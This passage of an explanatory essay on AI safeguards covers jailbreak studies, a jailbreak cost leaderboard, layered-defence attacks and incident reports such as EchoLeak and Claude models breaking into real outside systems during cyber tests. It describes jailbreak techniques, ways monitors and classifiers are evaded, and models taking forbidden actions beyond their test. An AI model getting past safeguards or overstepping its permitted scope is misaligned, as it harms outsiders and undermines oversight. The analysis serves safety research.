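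The essay's best evidence came from the board game Go, where researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games. KataGo's skill had not made it hard to beat. FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system with a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

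The essay's main concern was that the main model would learn to exploit its helpers. With a chatbot, a person does the exploiting, but the main model can still take part if it is jailbroken and follows instructions to disguise its answer. According to the essay, ordinary software had become much harder to break into over the years, while attacks on machine learning often remained alarmingly easy. Researchers have since tested whether developers can make these attacks harder.

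### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers developed by Anthropic's researchers, one for inputs and one for outputs. The researchers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, but purifying restricted chemicals is not. They use a language model without trained refusals to write requests and answers on each subject. They then translate and rephrase these, combine them with known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new threat, they can edit the list and generate more examples.

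The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six answered in the same detail.

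The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version increased the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In an automated test, the model alone refused 14% of jailbreak attempts, and the model with classifiers refused more than 95%. The classifiers therefore stopped at least 94% of the attempts that got past the model's own refusals.

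In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version with eight levels. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. By the end, four of the 339 participants had done so, and one had found what Anthropic judged to be a true universal jailbreak. The versions differed, so this does not contradict the earlier result, but it shows that thousands of hours of testing without a failure guarantee little.

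*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got past the older design. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless text. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who had not seen the question. The team responded with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it.

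Reading everything twice takes a lot of compute, so the final design works in two stages. A probe reads the main model's internal signals during every conversation, which adds almost no compute, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. The table compares the designs. A jailbreak is serious if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

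| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then external classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Attackers found one serious jailbreak of the final design in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. None of their attacks got all eight questions answered in at least half the detail. But there is only weak evidence that the final design is more robust than its predecessors. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

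The new design reduces computation much more clearly than it reduces refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the older design in their own table refused only 0.073% of requests. At the new rate, a service that handles ten million requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them, some correctly.

### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

Developers usually compare a new safeguard with their own previous one. Customers and regulators also need to know how it compares with other companies' safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to make that comparison. FAR.AI launched a leaderboard in July 2026 to try to provide one.

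In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four companies: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half were technical requests, which experts had checked to make sure they had little legitimate use. The other half stated a harmful purpose more openly.

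The team also collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. Some carry the harmful request, while others disguise it, add a false context or follow up on the first answer. A program combined them at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. Each candidate then went through three rounds for each model and domain:

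1. The team tried it on 8 requests and kept it if it worked on at least half.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 different requests, with the same pass mark.
3. It tried the remaining candidates on all 72 requests. A candidate that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether an answer complied, was relevant and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

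| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 candidates chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's success rate against Grok 4.5 was 77%, compared with 6.3% for random search. The expert had not tailored the candidates to any one model, so someone who did so could probably do better. The older models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also showed no universal jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 had none in biology, where the expert had found ten on its predecessor, but it had at least as many as its predecessor in every other domain.

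The automatic judge rarely called a safe answer harmful, but it missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers identified, and 33% of those in biology. If its misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only 67% on average, below the 75% pass mark. The ten biological jailbreaks found on the older Grok show that passing was still possible, but finding no jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the judge missed 11%.

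### How to put a price on a jailbreak

The leaderboard's headline prices come from a simple division of the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, Timm and colleagues use a fuller estimate:

cost = c × [K₁ + s(K − K₁)] × (N ÷ W) × R

Here c is the average price of a query. The attacker first tries each candidate on K₁ = 8 requests. A share s of the candidates pass, and the attacker tests these on K − K₁ = 95 more requests to confirm they are reliable. N is the number of candidates in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. R is at least 1 and is larger when the successful candidates are near-copies of each other, because counting each copy separately overstates the number of weaknesses.

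For example, suppose a query costs 5 cents and a tenth of candidates pass the first test. Each candidate then takes 8 + 9.5 = 17.5 queries on average. If 20 candidates in 1,000 work, the attacker tries about 50, which costs $43.75. If the successes are similar enough to make R equal 2, the estimate doubles to $87.50.

When the team finds no jailbreak, W is close to zero and the formula gives an unlimited cost. The team then sets W to 3, because if three successes were expected, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. This gives a lower bound of $14,200 on the cost.

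| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

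The strongest models cost more than a hundred times as much to break as Grok 4.5 by the simple measure. By the fuller one, they cost at least 139 times as much for chemical weapons and at least 69 times as much for cyber, and the table shows no gap in biology. The true gaps may be larger because $14,200 is a lower bound. The measures also differ on Grok's weakest domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports a price of $24 for cyber, while in the fuller estimate chemical is the cheapest and cyber the most expensive of the four domains where the team found a jailbreak. The ranking of the models held when the team varied its assumptions, so it is more reliable than any particular price.

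The companies have since released newer models. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would break the safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These per-attempt rates can't be converted into the cost of a universal jailbreak. The tracker covers 54 models on this test, far more than the leaderboard did at its launch.

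### What the price leaves out

The leaderboard tested only fixed attacks, which do not change in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt after each attempt because they are expensive to run at scale, though they can be especially effective against the strongest models. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested such an attack in early 2026. The only feedback its automated search, boundary point jailbreaking, uses is whether the safeguard blocked each request. The search produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and also got past the input classifier guarding OpenAI's GPT-5.

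Such a search triggers many blocks before it succeeds, so a company that judges each request separately may miss it, while one that monitors whole accounts has a good chance of noticing. The leaderboard's price includes only the cost of queries, not the time an attacker would lose to bans or the effort of opening new accounts. It also assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which most attackers would have to replace with their own work. A real attacker without special skill might therefore pay much more than $58.

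Other attackers might need far fewer resources, because the estimate assumes an attacker with an ordinary customer's access. An employee who can change a classifier's settings doesn't need a jailbreak, and a thief can run stolen weights without the classifier. Leaked details could also help an outsider. Sharma and colleagues withheld parts of their design for this reason, and Timm and colleagues restrict the full version of their report to governments, developers and established researchers. Neither team measured how much an attacker would save by having the classifier's rules or training data.

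A price is also a poor measure of how much harm a jailbreak could do. The leaderboard's judge looked for specific, usable instructions but did not check whether they were correct. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, two jailbreaks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49% respectively, so some jailbroken answers may be much worse than the model's best. Timm and colleagues cite newer research which found that this loss disappears as models become more capable. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a severity scale that grades a jailbreak by the abilities it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the scale to the scoring system for ordinary software flaws.

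FAR.AI's leaderboard counts only harmful answers, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also gives credit for answering harmless requests.

### When layers multiply the attacker's work

The value of an extra layer depends on whether the attacker can defeat the layers one at a time. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets past each of three layers, and the layers fail independently. If the attacker has to get past all three at once and learns nothing from failures, success takes about a billion attempts. If the attacker can see which layer blocked a request, and can keep the part of the attack that works and change the rest, about 3,000 attempts may be enough.

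In 2025, FAR.AI tested an attack called STACK, which targets a series of safeguards one layer at a time. It succeeded 71% of the time in scenarios where conventional attacks had never succeeded. A company can make such an attack harder by giving the same response whichever layer blocks a request, and by banning accounts before they make thousands of attempts.

Layers also help less if they make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts and found that the probe's scores matched an external classifier's less closely than two external classifiers' scores matched each other. The probe and one external classifier together also stopped more attacks than two external classifiers did, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. Timm and colleagues likewise advise developers to combine text filters with monitors of the model's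 internal signals or private reasoning.

The probe and the classifier were still trained on the same kind of examples, based on the same constitution. If the constitution omits a dangerous subject, both may let it through. If a model disguises an answer in code instead of refusing, the output classifier may also miss it. This is direct evidence that a failure of behaviour can weaken a safeguard, but it is the weaker form of the effect, because a classifier that also checks the request catches more of these answers.

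Layered safeguards can fail because of bugs in the ordinary software that runs them. In the bounty programme that tested Anthropic's first prototype, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach a participant after the output classifier had flagged harmful answers, so the participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Better training of the classifier could not have prevented the leak.

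### Whether one company's safeguards matter

An attacker whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5 instead. If several models are good enough for the attacker's purpose, the attacker only has to break the one that is cheapest to break. On the leaderboard's figures for chemical weapons, that costs $102, regardless of how much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on their classifiers.

The cheapest option may be a model that is not on the leaderboard. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skilled attackers got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of attempts, in every domain tested. A public jailbreak for the previous version worked on it unchanged. In November, FAR.AI reported rates of up to 99.4% for another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of their harmful requests and the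 sample answers behind their checklists. They also used open models to rate the technical requests, because commercial models often refused.

This objection is strongest for harm that a mediocre model can already help with. It is weaker where only the best model knows enough, because safeguards on that model then restrict access to abilities an attacker cannot get elsewhere. This benefit may last only until a less guarded model catches up, but as with withheld weights, even a short delay can help defenders. Switching models also takes effort, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that each failed attempt is another chance for somebody to notice.

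FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for every leading model, which requires defences that some developers already use. It suggests that governments could demand that their suppliers meet it. That could raise the price of the cheapest hosted model, but it would do little about models that people download and run without filters.

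## What incident reports show about how failures spread

Incidents can show whether failures spread outside experiments, though the order of events is often harder to establish there. The table compares four cases that became public in 2025 and 2026, using the same questions.

| Case | What failed first | What failed next | What limited the harm | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Behaviour, after a classifier missed the planted instructions | Confidentiality of users' data | Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it | Whether anyone else had found it |
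| Campaigns to copy Claude | Safeguards: checks on who could open an account | Confidentiality of the model's function | Detection and bans | How much the copying improved rival models |
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 | Behaviour and safeguards: a reworded request got past both | Availability, by government order | A new classifier, after which the government lifted the order | What officials believed the jailbreak could unlock |
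| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Safeguards: isolation from the internet | Behaviour, then the security of outside systems | Quick removal of a malicious package, and some luck | Why one model was so reckless |

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook and other office programs and can search a user's email. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw that it called EchoLeak. An attacker could email instructions to a Copilot user, who did not have to open the message. If the user later asked Copilot about a subject mentioned in the email, such as the company's leave policy, Copilot would find the email and follow the instructions. Copilot could then send the attacker private information from the user's earlier chats, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft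 365 Copilot*.

This closely resembles the leak in the email assistant example. Microsoft had safeguards that should have prevented it, including a classifier for injected instructions, a mechanism that removed links and images, and a rule restricting where a page could send data. Aim's attack got past all of them. The researchers had to design the attack to defeat each safeguard, so those failures were not caused by Copilot following the injected instructions.

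The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. A designer who removes any one of these three abilities prevents this kind of leak, even if the model is still easy to fool.

There is no public evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a customer. Microsoft said attackers had not accessed user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) also mentions no known malicious use. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" but the potential technical impact as "total", in an assessment that GCVE (2025) reproduces in its database of software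 flaws.

These statements may not be independent, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and Microsoft has the best records of what Copilot sent and where. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) dates the fix to May, about four months after Aim reported the flaw. EchoLeak shows that a behavioural failure could expose confidential data in a widely sold product, but not that a criminal ever exploited the flaw.

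### Campaigns to copy Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers, a form of model extraction known as distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax.

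Account checks failed first. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but resellers opened accounts under false pretences and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. The average was roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. Many of the requests looked harmless on their own, so Anthropic had to find the campaigns by comparing accounts.

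Claude was answering ordinary questions, and nobody had broken into a server or taken any weights. The case therefore matches the prediction that weak safeguards can let a rival copy a model's function without any behavioural failure.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it has since tightened checks on the types of account the campaigns exploited most, such as education and start-up accounts. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic later accused another Chinese company, Alibaba, of almost 29 million exchanges with Claude, more than the first three campaigns combined. The new checks may have done little to deter copying, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

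The benefit to the copiers is also uncertain. Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but its announcement includes no measurement of this. One way to measure it would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers. Anthropic also argues that the copies are unlikely to keep its safeguards. Its classifiers are not copied, but a company that copies Claude can train its own refusals and add its own filters, so the effect on safeguards depends on that company's choices.

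Anthropic made the attribution itself, based on internet addresses, payment patterns and details in the requests that, in two of the campaigns, pointed to particular employees. Other companies corroborated some of this. The three accused companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, since AI companies routinely distil their own models. Anthropic also used the disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. The accusation may still be true, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

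### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around Fable's restrictions on hacking. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that the model refused to review faulty code for security problems but would repair the same code when asked to fix it. To repair the code, the model had to find the flaws, and an attacker could use that information too.

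Public accounts do not make clear whether a trained refusal or a classifier had stopped the original request. The reworded one got past both. The consequences followed quickly:

- On Thursday 11 June, Amazon shared its findings with US officials. By the next morning, at least five other companies had also called the government about Fable.
- At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.
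- At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including its own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., all users had lost access.
- On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order did not apply to American customers, but they also lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Without that check, a ban on some users became an outage for everyone that lasted more than two weeks.

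This sequence of events differs from the others because its middle step was a political decision. The jailbreak did not disable anything, and other officials might have responded to the same report with a warning. There was also no attacker in the usual sense, since Amazon's researchers were testing the safeguards. The case shows that a behavioural weakness can lead to a company's product becoming unavailable, but not that it can do so by a technical route.

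The parties disagreed sharply about how serious the jailbreak was. Axios' sources said it gave access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. An official said other models did not pose the same threat because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. Another source called Anthropic "overly confident" and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

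Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. In a later account, it added that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

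Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and concluded that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the order. The letter's organiser, Alex Stamos, had spoken to technical staff involved and thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Amazon is both a rival of Anthropic and one of its major investors.

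The public evidence favours Anthropic on what this technique produced, because its comparison with older models is specific and others could repeat it. Officials may have been more worried about what else might get through the same gap, because Mythos can combine several vulnerabilities into a complete attack. That concern was reasonable, but no published evidence shows that the technique gave access to such abilities, and Kahn reports that it did not.

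Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, with partners that include Amazon. The first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A jailbreak that scores zero on this is graded CJS-0, however easy it is to use. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that helped someone find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been severe in December 2021 but would now score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's technique would presumably score zero too, if Anthropic's comparison is right. The scale is sensible, but Anthropic led the drafting, and the most important criterion matches its own argument in the dispute.

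Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the weakness without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but the company admits that it also flags more harmless coding requests. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, which was the weak point in later injection tests of Fable 5.1, so fixing one safeguard may have made another kind of attack easier.

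The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking "within hours" when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. These jailbreaks were broader than Amazon's technique, but the government had already asked OpenAI to limit access to a small group of partners. OpenAI says it dealt with the jailbreaks before the public release in July, so no public users lost access.

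### Cybersecurity tests that harmed outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into production systems at Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found. Anthropic discovered a fourth in August and added it to a longer account in September.

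All four incidents happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises. Anthropic had also left off the classifiers that guard its released models, which is normal when testing what a model can do.

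| Model | What it did to outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; in the run studied most closely, it copied and changed user records | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
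| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security firm's live database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The first safeguard to fail was the isolation of the test environment. But an open connection does no harm if the model stays within the exercise. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had been misled about where they were. If that were the whole explanation, the safeguard's failure would have caused the models' behaviour to fail too.

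Anthropic revised this view in September, after replaying the incidents. Its investigators restarted each model partway through the incident record, changed the evidence it was shown and observed what it did next. Such replays come close to a controlled experiment, which is rarely possible after an ordinary break-in.

The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps. The investigators also ran replays from just before the model committed to publishing the package. Stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it still took forbidden actions about 45% of the time. It stopped continuing by the same route only when told outright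 that it had reached a live public machine, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. In the replays, it took some action against the real system 69% of the time, mostly reading pages or user data. Adding a notice that access was not allowed cut this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

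A false belief about the environment therefore explains only part of what happened. Mythos 5's training may be one reason it acted recklessly. Anthropic had trained two versions, one of which practised accepting that some tasks were impossible. It released the version without those exercises, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. That decision was unrelated to the network settings, so the harm came largely from two separate weaknesses that happened to coincide, although the misleading instructions made the model's recklessness worse.

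A separate case supports this reading. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so no isolation had to fail first.

Anthropic's follow-up tests also provide direct evidence that bad behaviour can weaken a safeguard. The company ran the record of the Mythos 5 incident through a monitor that reads a model's actions and written reasoning after the fact. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the reasoning, which described everything as simulated, and about half when the reasoning was removed. Removing the reasoning would not always help, because the same monitor caught the internal research model only through that model's written account of the harm it had done. Other safeguards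 did better, and Fable 5's hacking classifiers would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

Several things limited the damage. PyPI, the public site where Mythos 5 had published its package, removed it within an hour. The 15 systems that installed it all seem to have belonged to security firms that deliberately collect suspicious software. The internal research model stopped, but that also looks like luck, since it backed away only about 5.5% of the time when Anthropic replayed that moment.

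In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and its pre-release checks had not predicted anything so severe.

### The record on stolen weights

The International AI Safety Report identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025, and none of the incidents described here is one. The campaigns to copy Claude collected its answers rather than its weights. Anthropic reports that none of the models in the three incidents it disclosed in July copied itself to an outside system. The company also says those tests ran on equipment with no access to its sensitive internal systems.

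The claim that a theft would defeat a company's filters therefore still rests on reasoning and on experiments with open-weight models. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because advanced state attacks seldom become public, as RAND's experts noted. A theft may also be harder to detect than a copying campaign, which leaves millions of requests in the company's logs, because a careful thief with an employee's password might leave very little trace.

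### How often failures spread

A single well-documented incident is enough to prove that one failure can lead to another. Estimating how often this happens requires knowing how many times it could have happened, and most reports don't include that number.

In Anthropic's July review, the rate of harm depends on which tests are counted. Six of 141,006 runs harmed outsiders, or about one in 23,500, but Mythos 5 caused severe harm four times in five in a simulated exercise that had no solution within the rules. The first figure covers a large collection of tests, most of which gave the model no reason to leave the exercise, while the second comes from a situation designed to tempt it to do so. Neither figure measures how likely a customer's assistant is to do something similar, which Anthropic considers unlikely in ordinary use.

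Public cases are also an unrepresentative sample. They probably overstate how often failures spread, since few people write reports about a planted instruction that a model ignored. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 failures occur in a year and 100 of them spread from one component to another. If companies disclose half of those 100, because they do more damage, and 5% of the rest, the public will learn of 50 failures that spread and 45 that did not. More than half of the known failures will have spread, although the true share is a tenth.

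Incident reports are a poor guide to how well safeguards work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of malicious operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Readers cannot tell from these cases how many operations went unnoticed. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents at four companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Calculating a rate from that count would require knowing how much work the agents did and how thoroughly the companies checked it.

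Incidents can go unnoticed until someone looks for them. One of Anthropic's four incidents dates from January 2026 and others from as early as April, but the company found none of them until OpenAI's disclosure prompted its review in July. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Three of the four cases in this section concern Anthropic, which may reflect how much it publishes more than how secure it is.

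Most of these accounts come from the company involved, and first accounts can be wrong. In July, Anthropic cited the internal research model's decision to stop as a reason for "cautious optimism", but replays later suggested that this had been luck. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. On 10 September, it corrected two details in its longer account, including how many neighbouring systems the internal model had entered.

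METR has called for independent investigations of incidents like these, and Anthropic has agreed to one. METR will be able to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers also have the same access to internal systems as employees, and that this raises questions about their independence. Investigators with this access can check far more than outsiders could, but Anthropic decides whether they keep it.
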